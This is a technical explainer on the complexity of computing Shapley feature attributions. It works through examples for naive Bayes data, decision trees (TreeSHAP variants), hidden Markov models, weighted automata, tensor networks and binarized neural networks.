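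*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) cites this theorem but calls the problem #P-hard, which is stronger than what the theorem states. A small change to the reduction supports the stronger claim. The change replaces each kᵢ with two numbers, M × 4ⁱ + kᵢ and M × 4ⁱ, where M is larger than 2c. An even split of the new list must put one number from each pair on each side, because otherwise the multiples of M wouldn't balance. All even splits then involve coalitions of the same size, so each raises φ₀ by the same amount. Dividing φ₀ − 1/2 by that amount and rounding gives the number of even splits, which is #P-hard to compute.

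### How many digits the probabilities need

The proof leaves a gap in how to write the probabilities down. A reduction has to be fast, so its output can't be exponentially longer than its input. The likelihood ratio e^(m kᵢ) requires P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = 0) to be at most e^(−m kᵢ). If m is 10 and kᵢ is a billion billion, kᵢ takes only 19 digits to write, but the probability has more than four billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The logistic regression proof avoids this problem because it uses m × kᵢ directly as the weight.

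Restricting the reduction to small numbers doesn't help, because we can then find the even splits quickly with the table of running totals from the previous section. If the table also records how many numbers went into each total, we can compute φ₀ from it, since a coalition's contribution depends only on its size and sum. So if the probabilities in this construction are short enough to write out in full, the attribution is easy to compute.

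Van den Broeck and colleagues assume that all parameters are rational, but don't discuss their length. Powers of e are not rational. Using powers of 2 instead would fix that, but wouldn't make the probabilities any shorter. Companeetz and colleagues don't mention the issue when they cite the theorem, and neither do Marzouk and colleagues in their main text.

The proof works if the description of the distribution gives logarithms of the likelihood ratios, or uses a compact notation for tiny probabilities, such as 2^(−1000000). Many programs already store log-probabilities to avoid rounding tiny numbers to zero. The proof doesn't establish that attribution is hard when probabilities are written as ordinary decimals or fractions. The hardness proof for datasets in the next section doesn't have this problem, because each row has equal weight.

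### Other models and distributions

The hardness carries over to larger classes of distributions. Van den Broeck and colleagues list several classes that can represent every naive Bayes distribution:

- Bayesian networks, which draw the dependencies as arrows and give each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents. A naive Bayes distribution is a network with arrows only from X₀ to the other features.
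- Markov networks and factor graphs, which multiply together functions of small groups of variables. For naive Bayes, one function of X₀ and Xᵢ for each child is enough.
- Decomposable probabilistic circuits, which compute probabilities with gates that add and multiply, where the inputs to each multiplication gate depend on separate features.

In a general Bayesian network, computing even one conditional probability is #P-hard. The theorem adds new information about networks of bounded treewidth, whose diagrams are close to trees. Engineers often choose these networks and the circuits because conditional probabilities are easy to compute in them. The theorem shows that fast conditional probabilities don't guarantee fast observational attributions.

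The result also extends to any class of models that includes a function of X₀ alone. If a model returns c₁ when x₀ = 1 and c₀ when x₀ = 0, its attributions are those of x₀ multiplied by c₁ − c₀. For example, a logistic regression with weight 1 on x₀ and no other weights returns 0.731 when x₀ = 1 and 0.5 when x₀ = 0. In the flu example, its attribution for flu is 0.231 × 0.204, or about 0.047. Linear regressions, decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks can all represent such a function, so the result applies to all of them. Restricting the class of models led to fast algorithms for independent features, but it doesn't help with naive Bayes data.

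These extensions have the same gap about digits as the original theorem. For circuits, the result for datasets can be used to avoid it, because a circuit with one branch per row can represent any dataset.

The attributions remain hard to compute even when the model returns a feature that influences no others, instead of the class, which influences all of them. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this with a network that has hidden variables, which take part in the distribution but are not features of the model. They add a copy of X₀ and then a copy of that copy, and hide everything except the last copy and the original children. The model returns the last copy, which has no outgoing arrows. The remaining features have the same joint distribution as before, so the attributions are the same and just as hard to compute.

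### Putting the class first

The hard sum runs over coalitions that don't contain X₀. Companeetz and colleagues show that leaving these coalitions out makes attribution much easier. They study asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. These values use the observational rule but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the arrows of the naive Bayes distribution represent causes, X₀ comes first in every permitted order.

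Once we know X₀, the other features are independent, with probabilities P(Xᵢ = 1 | X₀ = x₀). Their asymmetric values are therefore ordinary Shapley values for independent features, so the methods from the previous section apply. The asymmetric value of X₀ is v({0}) − v(∅), the difference between two expected outputs. Companeetz and colleagues prove that a class of models has tractable asymmetric values for naive Bayes data exactly when it has tractable Shapley values for independent features. Both are tractable for decision trees and linear regressions, and neither is for logistic regression.

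For the rule that approves the drug for patients with flu, the asymmetric values are 0.5, 0 and 0, the same as the interventional ones. For 2x₀ + x₁, the asymmetric values are 1.4, 0.1 and 0, while the interventional values are 1, 0.5 and 0. Flu gets the extra 0.4 because it makes fever more likely, and fever gets credit only for the remaining uncertainty about whether a flu patient has a fever. This split is reasonable if flu causes fever. But a naive Bayes distribution can describe data equally well when its arrows have no causal meaning, and then there is no causal reason to put the class first.

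## A decision tree explained against a dataset

In practice, people mostly take the distribution of their features from a dataset, usually the training data or a sample of it, and give each of its m rows probability 1/m. This is called the empirical distribution. For a decision tree under this distribution, interventional attributions are quick to compute exactly, but observational attributions are #P-hard to compute, even if the tree has a single test.

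### One input and one reference row

An interventional attribution is the average of the baseline attributions computed with each row of the data as the reference, so it is enough to know how to explain an input x against a single reference row z. The standard algorithm is interventional TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020 without a proof. Laberge and Pequignot supplied one in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022).

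The proof handles each leaf separately. Each leaf contributes its value if the input reaches it and 0 if it doesn't, and the tree's output is the sum of these contributions. The Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values, so we can explain each leaf as if it were a separate model and add up the results.

For a coalition S, the tree runs on a hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. Take one leaf with value v and look at the tests on the path to it:

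- If x and z both pass a test, the hybrid always passes it.
- If both fail a test, the hybrid never reaches the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.
- If only x passes, the hybrid passes when S contains the tested feature. Let A be the set of these features.
- If only z passes, the hybrid passes when S lacks the tested feature. Let B be the set of these features.

A path can test the same feature more than once, so a feature may be in both A and B. No coalition can both contain and lack that feature, so the leaf again contributes nothing. Otherwise, the hybrid reaches the leaf exactly when S contains all of A and none of B.

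Features outside A and B make no difference, so we can drop them and compute the Shapley values for the remaining a + b features, where a and b are the sizes of A and B. A feature in A changes the output only if it arrives after the rest of A and before all of B. It then raises the output from 0 to v. A feature in B changes the output only if it arrives after all of A and before the rest of B, and it lowers the output from v to 0. The Shapley weights of these two events give the attributions:

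- each feature in A gets v × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!
- each feature in B gets −v × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

The sum over exponentially many coalitions has shrunk to one term per feature.

### A loan applicant

An example tree predicts the risk of default, in percent. It first tests whether income is below 30,000. If so, it returns 40 for debts above 10,000 and 20 for smaller debts. If not, it returns 24 for applicants under 25 and 4 for older ones.

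The applicant is 40 years old, with an income of 25,000 and debts of 15,000, so the tree returns 40. The reference row is a 22-year-old with an income of 50,000 and debts of 5,000, for whom the tree returns 24.

| Leaf | Value | A | B | Income | Debts | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debts | 40 | income, debts | none | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Low income, low debts | 20 | income | debts | +10 | −10 | 0 |
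| High income, under 25 | 24 | none | income, age | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| High income, 25 or over | 4 | age | income | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | | | | 16 | 10 | −10 |

The totals add up to 16, the difference between 40 and 24. Age gets −10 even though the tree never tests the applicant's age when it makes the prediction. The tree tests age in coalitions where the income comes from the reference row, and in those coalitions changing the age from 22 to 40 lowers the risk from 24 to 4.

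We now add a second reference row, a 50-year-old with an income of 60,000 and debts of 20,000, for whom the tree returns 4. This person falls on the same side of the debt and age tests as the applicant, so income gets the whole difference of 36. Averaging over the two rows gives 26 for income, 5 for debts and −5 for age. The three values add up to 26, the difference between the applicant's output of 40 and the average reference output of 14.

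### Running time

A program can avoid checking every leaf by walking down from the root and keeping track of A and B. When x and z take the same branch, it follows that branch. When they take different branches, it follows only x's if the feature is already in A and only z's if the feature is already in B. If the feature is in neither, it explores both branches, adding the feature to A on x's branch and to B on z's.

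Laberge and Pequignot show that a simple version of this takes time proportional to the number of internal nodes plus the number of leaves times the number of features. The version in the SHAP library takes time proportional only to the number of nodes. For an ensemble that adds or averages its trees' outputs, the program explains each tree and combines the results the same way.

The total time is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the number of reference rows times the total number of nodes in the trees. Explaining 1,000 inputs against 1,000 rows, with 500 trees of 100 nodes each, can take up to 50 billion node visits. This is polynomial time, but slow enough that people often use a small sample of their data. Marzouk and colleagues show that interventional attribution for trees stays polynomial when a hidden Markov model replaces the dataset.

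Newer algorithms avoid comparing every input with every row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents one called WOODELF, which uses the fact that a leaf's contribution depends only on which tests x passes and which tests z passes. In the paper's example, the path to a leaf with value 4 requires age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The input x passes the first and third tests, which gives the pattern 101. The reference row z passes the second and third, which gives 011. So A contains age, which contributes +2, and B contains sugar, which contributes −2.

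Every other reference row with the pattern 011 leads to the same contributions, so WOODELF counts the rows with each pattern once and reuses the counts for every input. The running time then grows with the number of inputs plus the number of rows, instead of their product. Nadel and Wettenstein credit an earlier algorithm, PLTreeSHAP (2023), with the same improvement. In one of their tests, WOODELF explained 3 million inputs against 5 million rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the best earlier method on any hardware needed 44 minutes. A path with D tests has up to 2ᴰ patterns, which makes deep trees a problem for this approach, and *WOODELF-HD* (2026) is a variant designed for them.

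### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

An older algorithm, published by Lundberg, Erion and Lee in 2018, needs no reference data. It uses the number of training rows that reached each node, which is stored in the tree. To compute v(S), it starts at the root. If a node tests a feature in S, the algorithm follows x's branch. Otherwise it computes the values of both branches and averages them, weighted by their counts.

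This algorithm computes something other than the observational v(S), although Lundberg, Erion and Lee claimed that it computes v(S). Users pointed out the discrepancy in a GitHub discussion, and Van den Broeck and colleagues give a small counterexample. Laberge and Pequignot still call the algorithm "Conditional TreeSHAP".

The dataset has two binary features and six rows: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree tests X₁ at the root and X₂ below it. If we know only that X₂ = 0, the observational rule uses the three rows with that value. X₁ is 0 in two of them, so the rule gives weight 2/3 to the output for (0,0) and 1/3 to the output for (1,0). The algorithm instead gives each of these outputs weight 1/2, because it starts at the root, where X₁ is unknown and the six rows split evenly. It uses the value of X₂ only below the root, after it has fixed these weights.

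For this coalition, the algorithm's answer happens to match the interventional rule. Now suppose we know only X₁ = 0. The algorithm goes to the node for X₁ = 0, where two rows have X₂ = 0 and one has X₂ = 1, so it uses the weights 2/3 and 1/3. These match the observational rule, while the interventional weights are 1/2 and 1/2. The algorithm therefore matches different rules for different coalitions, even on the same tree.

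To see the effect on the attributions, let the model return 12 for (0,0) and 0 for everything else, and explain the input (0,0):

| | Observational | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(S), nothing known | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| v(S), X₁ known | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| v(S), X₂ known | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| v(S), both known | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Attribution of X₁ | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Attribution of X₂ | 4 | 4 | 3 |

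Swapping the two features would change neither the model nor the data, and both standard rules give the features equal credit. The path-dependent algorithm gives more to X₁ because the tree tests it first. A tree that tests X₂ first computes the same function, but its path-dependent attributions are 3 and 5.

If the features are independent in the training data, all three methods agree, because the share of rows taking each branch does not depend on tests of other features higher in the tree. Features in real data are rarely independent, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes the path-dependent version as the most widely used for tree ensembles, because it is fast.

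### Faster path-dependent algorithms

For each prediction, the original path-dependent algorithm takes time proportional to L × D² for a tree with L leaves and depth D. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a later method, Linear TreeShap, that takes time proportional to L × D, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it is numerically unstable. Their own algorithm replaces the Shapley sum with an integral.

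Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p. The Shapley value of i is therefore its expected effect at time p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1.

This average is easy to compute because the path-dependent value of a leaf is a product, with one factor for each feature on the path. In the six-row example, only the leaf for (0,0) contributes. Its value is 12, multiplied by 1/2 if X₁ is unknown and by 2/3 if X₂ is unknown. When X₁ arrives, its factor rises by 1/2, from 1/2 to 1. At time p, the expected factor for X₂ is (1 − p) × 2/3 + p, which averages 5/6 over all p. The attribution of X₁ is therefore 12 × 1/2 × 5/6 = 5, as in the table.

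If a path has d different features, the expected effect is a polynomial in p of degree at most d − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, finds the average of such a polynomial exactly from its values at d/2 points (rounded up to a whole number). Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, which is exact for up to 16 different features per path, apart from rounding error. In their tests, it was accurate to the limits of single precision even for very deep trees. On 12 benchmarks, their program ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the same kind of integration for a wider class of games whose values are products.

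### Why exact observational attribution is hard

For a single coalition S, the observational rule is also easy to apply to a dataset. We scan the rows, keep those that agree with x on the features in S, and average the model's outputs for them. With 20 features and 10,000 rows, doing this for every coalition takes about a million scans, or 10 billion row checks, which a computer can manage. With 60 features, there are far too many coalitions to go through.

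Under the interventional rule, every row has weight 1/m in every coalition, so we can compute the attributions for each row separately and average them. Under the observational rule, a matching row has weight 1 divided by the number of matching rows. That number changes between coalitions and depends on all the other rows, so we can't handle the rows one at a time.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that this makes exact attribution #P-hard. Their theorem covers every class of models that includes, for each feature, a model that depends on that feature alone, such as a decision tree with one test.

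In the proof, all features are yes/no and the input to explain is all ones. The model returns x₀, and X₀ is 1 only in the row being explained. Let r(S) be the number of rows that have ones in every column of S. As long as X₀ is unknown, one of the r(S) matching rows has output 1 and the others have output 0, so v(S) = 1/r(S). Once X₀ is known, the expected output is 1. If there are n other features, the attribution of X₀ is

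φ₀ = 1 − Σ_S a_|S| / r(S), with a_k = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

For example, let the rows for (X₀, X₁, X₂) be (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). All three rows match when nothing is known, two match when only X₁ or only X₂ is known, and one matches when both are known. The attribution is 1 − (1/3 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 7/18.

Next, we show that a fast way to compute φ₀ would let us count the coalitions of each size that match a given number of rows. We do this by computing φ₀ for many modified versions of the dataset. Adding g rows with X₀ = 0 and ones everywhere else changes each 1/r(S) to 1/(r(S) + g). Adding columns changes the weights a_k. Each version gives one linear equation in the counts, and together the equations have exactly one solution. If the dataset has m′ rows besides the one being explained, (m′ + 1)(n + 1) versions are enough.

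Van den Broeck and colleagues add columns of zeros, so the all-ones input no longer appears in the data and they need the convention that v(S) = 0 when no row matches. Adding copies of X₀ instead gives equivalent equations without this convention, because X₀ contributes nothing to a coalition that already includes a copy of it. So the problem is hard even when the input is one of the rows.

Finally, the counts solve a #P-hard special case of the charity shop rota problem. In this case, the shop has two teams of volunteers, and each shift needs at least one of two people, one from each team. We can represent the rota as a table with a row for each member of the first team and a column for each member of the second, with 0 where the two people share a shift and 1 where they don't. If a set S of the second team is absent, a member of the first team can also be absent exactly when their row has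 ones in all the columns of S. If r′(S) people meet this condition, there are 2 to the power r′(S) ways to choose which of them are absent. Adding this up over all S gives the number of ways to staff the shop.

In the example above, removing X₀ and the explained row leaves the table with rows (1,0) and (0,1), which represents two shifts with no volunteers in common. Each shift can be staffed in three ways, so there are nine ways to staff both. The formula gives the same answer, 2² + 2¹ + 2¹ + 2⁰ = 9. For large tables, this counting problem is #P-hard, as Provan and Ball showed in 1983.

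Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that path-dependent TreeSHAP can't be repaired to give exact observational values in polynomial time. Any dataset of yes/no features can be written as a tree at most about twice its size, so describing the distribution with a tree doesn't make the problem easier.

Marzouk and colleagues list this problem as NP-hard instead of #P-hard in their summary of results, and credit Van den Broeck and colleagues for the result in their text. The two labels are compatible, because every #P-hard problem is also NP-hard. The yes/no version, which asks whether φ₀ exceeds a threshold, is no easier than computing φ₀. Since φ₀ is a fraction whose denominator isn't too long to write down, we can find it exactly by binary search over thresholds.

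### When no value repeats

The hard datasets have many rows that share values. If no value in any column repeats, exact observational attribution is trivial. Once any feature of x is known, the only matching row is x, so v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. The first feature in an ordering therefore gets the whole difference between f(x) and the mean output. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orderings, so each gets (f(x) − mean)/n, whatever the model is.

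In the loan example, the observational attributions are uninformative. If we add the applicant to the two reference rows, no income, debt or age appears twice. The applicant's output exceeds the average of 22.67 by 17.33, and the observational rule splits this difference equally, giving each of the three features 5.78. Even a feature that the tree never tests would get an equal share. The interventional attributions against the same three rows are 17.33 for income, 3.33 for debts and −3.33 for age.

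If x shares no feature values with any row in the dataset, no row matches and the conditional average is undefined. Practical methods for continuous data therefore group similar rows or fit a distribution to the data. Their results depend on the grouping or the fitted distribution as well as on the model.

### What the software computes

The SHAP library's documentation lists three settings for its tree explainer. The "interventional" setting requires a background dataset of reference rows, and "tree_path_dependent" uses the counts stored in the tree. The default since version 0.47 is "auto", which chooses the interventional method if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent one otherwise. None of these settings computes exact observational attributions.

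The documentation recommends a background of 100 to 1,000 random rows because the interventional method's running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The attributions are exact for that sample but only estimates for the full dataset. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, logs a message when the library uses only some of the background rows it receives.

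Users should also check which model output the library explains. The default is the raw output, which is the log-odds for a yes/no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree ensembles. The library can explain probabilities only with the interventional method.

Other libraries also favour the path-dependent method. It is the default in shapiq, which can use WOODELF for large datasets. XGBoost has its own path-dependent code, and Wettenstein and colleagues merged their faster algorithm into it. The announcement of version 3.3.0 cites their paper (XGBoost, 2026). The SHAP library calls this code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so its users get the faster algorithm too.

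With the "auto" setting, adding a background dataset can therefore change the attributions even if that dataset is the model's training data. Suppose the counts in the loan tree came from the three rows above. Without a background dataset, the applicant's attributions would be 20.67 for income, 0 for debts and −3.33 for age. With the same three rows as the background, they would be 17.33, 3.33 and −3.33. Debts get 0 in the path-dependent version because the applicant is the only person in the data with a low income, so the branch for low income and low debts has a count of zero.

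## Sequence data from a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes sequences in which each symbol depends on an unobserved state. Suppose the weather goes through unsettled and settled spells. Each day is rainy (r) with probability 0.9 in an unsettled spell and 0.1 in a settled one, and otherwise sunny (s). Either kind of spell continues to the next day with probability 0.8, and both are equally likely on the first day. We see only the string of rainy and sunny days. The days are dependent features, because rain today suggests an unsettled spell and so makes rain tomorrow more likely.

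Interventional attribution takes polynomial time for several kinds of model when the data distribution is a hidden Markov model. The algorithm represents the model, the distribution and the Shapley weights all as weighted automata.

### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a short list of numbers. It consists of a start vector α, a square matrix A_σ for each symbol σ, and an end vector β. For a string w of length L, its output is

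f(w) = αᵀ × A_{w₁} × A_{w₂} × … × A_{w_L} × β.

For example, a simple flood model might score one point for every pair of consecutive rainy days. Its list holds three numbers: the constant 1, a 1 or 0 for whether the last day was rainy, and the number of pairs so far. The start vector is (1, 0, 0), the end vector is (0, 0, 1), and the matrices, written row by row, are

A_r = [1 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 1] and A_s = [1 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1].

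On the string rrr, the list goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 2). The end vector picks out the last number, so the score is 2.

Marzouk and colleagues study these automata because other researchers have proposed them as more transparent stand-ins for neural networks, and because several common models can be translated into them.

An HMM has the same form. For each hidden state, its list holds the probability that the model has produced the string so far and will be in that state next. For the weather, the start vector is (0.5, 0.5) and the end vector is (1, 1). The matrix for rain is [0.72 0.18; 0.02 0.08]. The entry 0.72 is the chance of rain in an unsettled spell (0.9) times the chance that the spell continues (0.8). Reading rr takes the list from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.37, 0.13) and then to (0.269, 0.077). The last two numbers add up to 0.346, the probability of rain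 on both days.

### Adding up over every string

We can sum an automaton's outputs over all strings of a given length without listing the strings by adding its matrices first. For the flood model, A_r + A_s = [2 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 2]. Applying this matrix three times takes (1, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 4), so the eight three-day strings contain 4 rainy pairs in total. This works because multiplying out (A_r + A_s)³ produces the matrix product for each string exactly once. For 60 days, 60 multiplications replace a sum over 2⁶⁰ strings.

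We can also multiply two automata. The new automaton's list contains every product of a number from one list and a number from the other, and its output is the product of the two outputs. Multiplying the flood model by the weather HMM gives an automaton with six numbers that outputs f(w) × P(w). Summing this output over all three-day strings gives the model's average score, 0.692.

### Coalitions as patterns

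Marzouk and colleagues write a coalition as a pattern, with the placeholder # for each unknown symbol. If the input is rrr and we know only the first and third days, the pattern is r#r. Two operations then express the interventional rule:

- do(p, z, w) fills the placeholders of the pattern p with symbols from a random string z, and takes the other symbols from the input w.
- swap(p, wᵢ, i) replaces the placeholder at position i with the input's own symbol, which adds feature i to the coalition.

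The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_p weight(p) × Σ_z P(z) × [ f(do(swap(p, wᵢ, i), z, w)) − f(do(p, z, w)) ],

where p runs over the patterns with a placeholder at i. A pattern with k placeholders has Shapley weight (k − 1)!(L − k)!/L!, so an automaton can compute the weight by counting placeholders.

Another automaton handles "do". It reads the pattern, the random string and a proposed result side by side, and outputs 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. At each position, it only checks that the result matches the random string if the pattern has a placeholder there, and matches the input otherwise. A slightly altered version also performs the swap by requiring the result to have the input's symbol at position i, whatever the pattern contains there.

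The algorithm multiplies each of these two automata by the model and sums out the result string. It then subtracts one from the other, multiplies by the HMM, and sums out the random string. Finally, it multiplies by the Shapley weights and sums out the pattern, which leaves φᵢ. For baseline attribution, we replace the HMM with one that always produces the reference string.

The running time is polynomial in the length L of the string, the number of symbols, and the sizes of the model and the HMM. The bounds stated for the steps of the published construction combine to one that grows as L⁹, and Marzouk and colleagues leave speeding it up to later work. A faster method goes through the string once, using a table with an entry for each combination of placeholder count, model state and hidden state. Its work grows only as L². With 60 days, the flood model and the weather HMM, the table has 61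 × 3 × 2 = 366 entries.

For the input rrr, the interventional attributions are 0.327, 0.654 and 0.327. The middle day gets twice as much because it belongs to both pairs. The observational attributions are 0.388, 0.533 and 0.388, since rain on the first or last day also makes rain on the other days more likely. With three days, we can find both sets of attributions by going through all eight coalitions.

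### The global version

The same paper covers global attributions, defined as the average of φᵢ over inputs drawn from the distribution. To compute this average, the algorithm has the automata read the input as one more string and sums over it, using the HMM a second time.

For the interventional rule, however, this average is always zero. If we exchange the input and the reference in a baseline attribution, every feature's share keeps its size and changes its sign. The interventional average runs over all pairs of inputs and references drawn from the same distribution, so the shares cancel. The observational average is zero as well, because averaging v(S) over the inputs gives the model's overall mean for every S. (A corollary in the paper's appendix lists the global observational problem as #P-hard, but the paper's main table lists the local one, which must be what it means.)

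The global baseline version can be nonzero. By the same exchange, it equals the negative of the interventional attribution of the reference input. People usually rank features by overall importance by averaging the absolute values of their attributions, and the theorem doesn't cover this average.

### Trees and linear models as automata

The loan tree from the previous section shows how the translation works. Let its three yes/no features be low income, high debts and age under 25, in that order. Each leaf corresponds to a pattern:

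| Pattern | Output |
|---|---|
| 11# | 40 |
| 10# | 20 |
| 0#1 | 24 |
| 0#0 | 4 |

An automaton with one more state than there are features can check whether an input fits a leaf's pattern, and output the leaf's value if it does and zero otherwise. Every input fits exactly one pattern, so the outputs of the four automata add up to the tree's output. To add automata, we place their lists side by side and let each automaton update its own part. A regression ensemble is a weighted sum of trees, so we can build its automaton the same way.

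To represent a linear regression, an automaton must keep a running total, as the flood model does. The paper's construction instead puts the regression weights along a single chain of states, which multiplies them. In the paper's example, the terms for the input (0,0) are 1 and −1, which should add up to 0, but the chain gives −1. Using a separate chain for each feature and adding their outputs fixes this, and the theorem still holds.

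For tabular data, the paper arranges the features in any fixed order and uses HMMs whose probabilities can differ between positions. These include many of the distributions from earlier sections. If the hidden state never changes, the HMM is a naive Bayes distribution with the class hidden. If the hidden state also identifies a row of a dataset, and each position produces that row's value for the corresponding feature, the HMM is the dataset's empirical distribution.

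### The gap under HMM data

For decision trees, regression ensembles, linear regression and weighted automata, baseline and interventional attribution take polynomial time when the data come from a hidden Markov model, while observational attribution is #P-hard. The model, distribution and input are the same in each case, so the difference in complexity comes only from the value function.

Marzouk and colleagues derive the #P-hardness from the theorem about naive Bayes data, whose proof has the gap described earlier about the length of the probabilities. Using the hardness proof for datasets instead avoids this gap, because an HMM with one hidden state per row can represent any dataset using only short fractions. But for HMMs with only two hidden states, the proof of hardness still depends on the naive Bayes theorem.

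### Markov chains without hidden states

Observational attribution can be tractable even when features depend on each other. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) study Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They prove that observational attributions for weighted automata and decision trees can be computed in polynomial time. They assume that every starting and transition probability is above zero, so that no coalition requires conditioning on an impossible event. The result extends to regression ensembles and linear regressions because these can be translated into weighted automata.

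| Value function | Markov chain | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Interventional | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Observational | Polynomial time | #P-hard |

The algorithm resembles the interventional one, except that a random string z has weight P(z)/P(p) if it fits the pattern p, and 0 otherwise. Here P(p) is the probability that a random string fits p. Automata can multiply but generally can't divide, so the hard part is finding an automaton that outputs 1/P(p).

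In a Markov chain, P(p) splits into simple factors. Suppose the weather itself is a chain, where each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8. For the pattern r#r#s, we need the chance of rain on day 1, of rain on day 3 given rain on day 1, and of sun on day 5 given rain on day 3:

P(r#r#s) = 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.1088.

The figure 0.68 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, because the weather either stays the same twice or changes twice. Each factor depends only on the current symbol and on the last known symbol and its position. An automaton can therefore store these and multiply by 1/0.5, 1/0.68 and 1/0.32 as it reads the string. The number of states it needs grows with the number of symbols times the square of the string's length.

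The assumption is strong for tabular data. If a chain orders the features as income, age and debts, then income gives no further information about debts once we know the age. The assumption is more natural for measurements ordered in time or space.

### What the hidden state adds

In a hidden Markov model, unlike in a Markov chain, earlier symbols can still affect predictions of the next symbol when the current one is known. In the original weather HMM, the probability of rain on day 3 given rain on day 2 is 0.692. It rises to 0.722 if day 1 was also rainy and falls to 0.625 if day 1 was sunny, because day 1 gives further evidence about the hidden state, which is the kind of spell.

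We can still compute P(p) for any one pattern by summing the probabilities for the different hidden states. But the reciprocal of a sum doesn't split into factors, and an automaton that stored everything relevant might need a separate state for every coalition. The same obstacle arises with datasets, and the interventional rule again avoids it by giving each random string the same weight in every coalition.

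Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest that their method extends easily to higher-order chains, in which each symbol depends on the last few symbols. This can't be true in general unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, because even a second-order chain can encode a hidden state in its symbols. For example, if we write the row number before each value in a dataset, row 7 with values 0, 1, 1 becomes 7, 0, 7, 1, 7, 1, and each symbol depends only on the two before it.

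In a coalition without any row numbers, the observational rule has to average over the matching rows, as it does for the dataset. A coalition with a row number reveals the whole row. The row numbers therefore play the same role as the extra copies of X₀ in the dataset proof, and the proof carries over. (This chain has some transition probabilities of zero, but replacing them with tiny positive numbers changes the attributions too little to affect the argument.)

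### Tensor networks and parallel computation

A model with 60 yes/no features can be written as a table with 2⁶⁰ entries, one for each input. A tensor is such a table, with one index per feature. A tensor network stores a large tensor as small ones joined by summing over shared indices. In a tensor train, the small tensors form a chain, and each contains one matrix for every value of its feature. A weighted automaton that reads strings of a fixed length is therefore a tensor train with the same matrices at every position.

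Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend the interventional method to this setting. They write the model, the distribution and the Shapley weights as tensor networks and combine them into one network that holds the attributions of every feature for every possible input. Fixing the indices at the values of x then gives the attributions for x. The method is exact for networks of any shape, but arbitrary networks can require a great deal of computation and are much harder to work with than tensor trains.

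For tensor trains, the paper proves a stronger result than polynomial time, which is that the problem is in the class NC. This means that if the number of processors can grow polynomially with the problem's size, the time needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Chains of matrices suit parallel computation because we can group the multiplications in any way. Multiplying 64 matrices one after another takes 63 steps. With enough processors, we can multiply them in pairs to get 32 matrices, then 16, and so on, and finish in six rounds.

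The tensor train for the Shapley weights has matrices with n² rows and columns, and the paper shows how to build it in time proportional to log n with about n³ processors, or 216,000 for 60 features. This bound means that the problem doesn't require a long sequence of dependent steps, but it doesn't predict the speed on a particular graphics card. The result also covers decision trees, additive tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, since they can all be converted into tensor trains.

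### Binarized neural networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* also applies the method to binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or +1. Each neuron counts the inputs whose signs match those of their weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold R.

The paper finds that interventional attribution remains hard for these networks even if the depth (the number of layers) is fixed. If the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed instead, computing the attributions takes polynomial time at any depth.

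An automaton can simulate the network by reading the features one at a time and keeping a running count for each neuron in the first layer. The final counts determine the first layer's outputs, which determine everything the later layers do. Extra layers therefore add little work, but width matters because every extra neuron in the first layer multiplies the number of possible combinations of counts. With 60 features, there are at most 61³ (about 227,000) combinations for three neurons and at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ for ten.

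Small thresholds reduce this number, because each neuron's count can be capped at R. If R is 5, each count has only six possible values, so ten neurons have about 60 million combinations, no matter how many features there are. This fits the paper's further result that attribution is efficient for arbitrarily large networks if both the width and the thresholds are bounded. Earlier work by Jia and Rinard showed that keeping the thresholds small during training also makes such networks easier to verify. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the width, reaching 6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, at 100 neurons. The method is therefore practical only for very narrow networks.

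## Tree ensembles that vote, and neural networks

For a single decision tree explained against a dataset, switching from the observational to the interventional rule turns a #P-hard problem into one that a program can solve quickly. The switch doesn't help with tree ensembles that vote, or with most neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues prove that even baseline attribution is hard for these models, although it uses a single reference input and no probabilities. (The narrow binarized networks from the previous section are an exception.)

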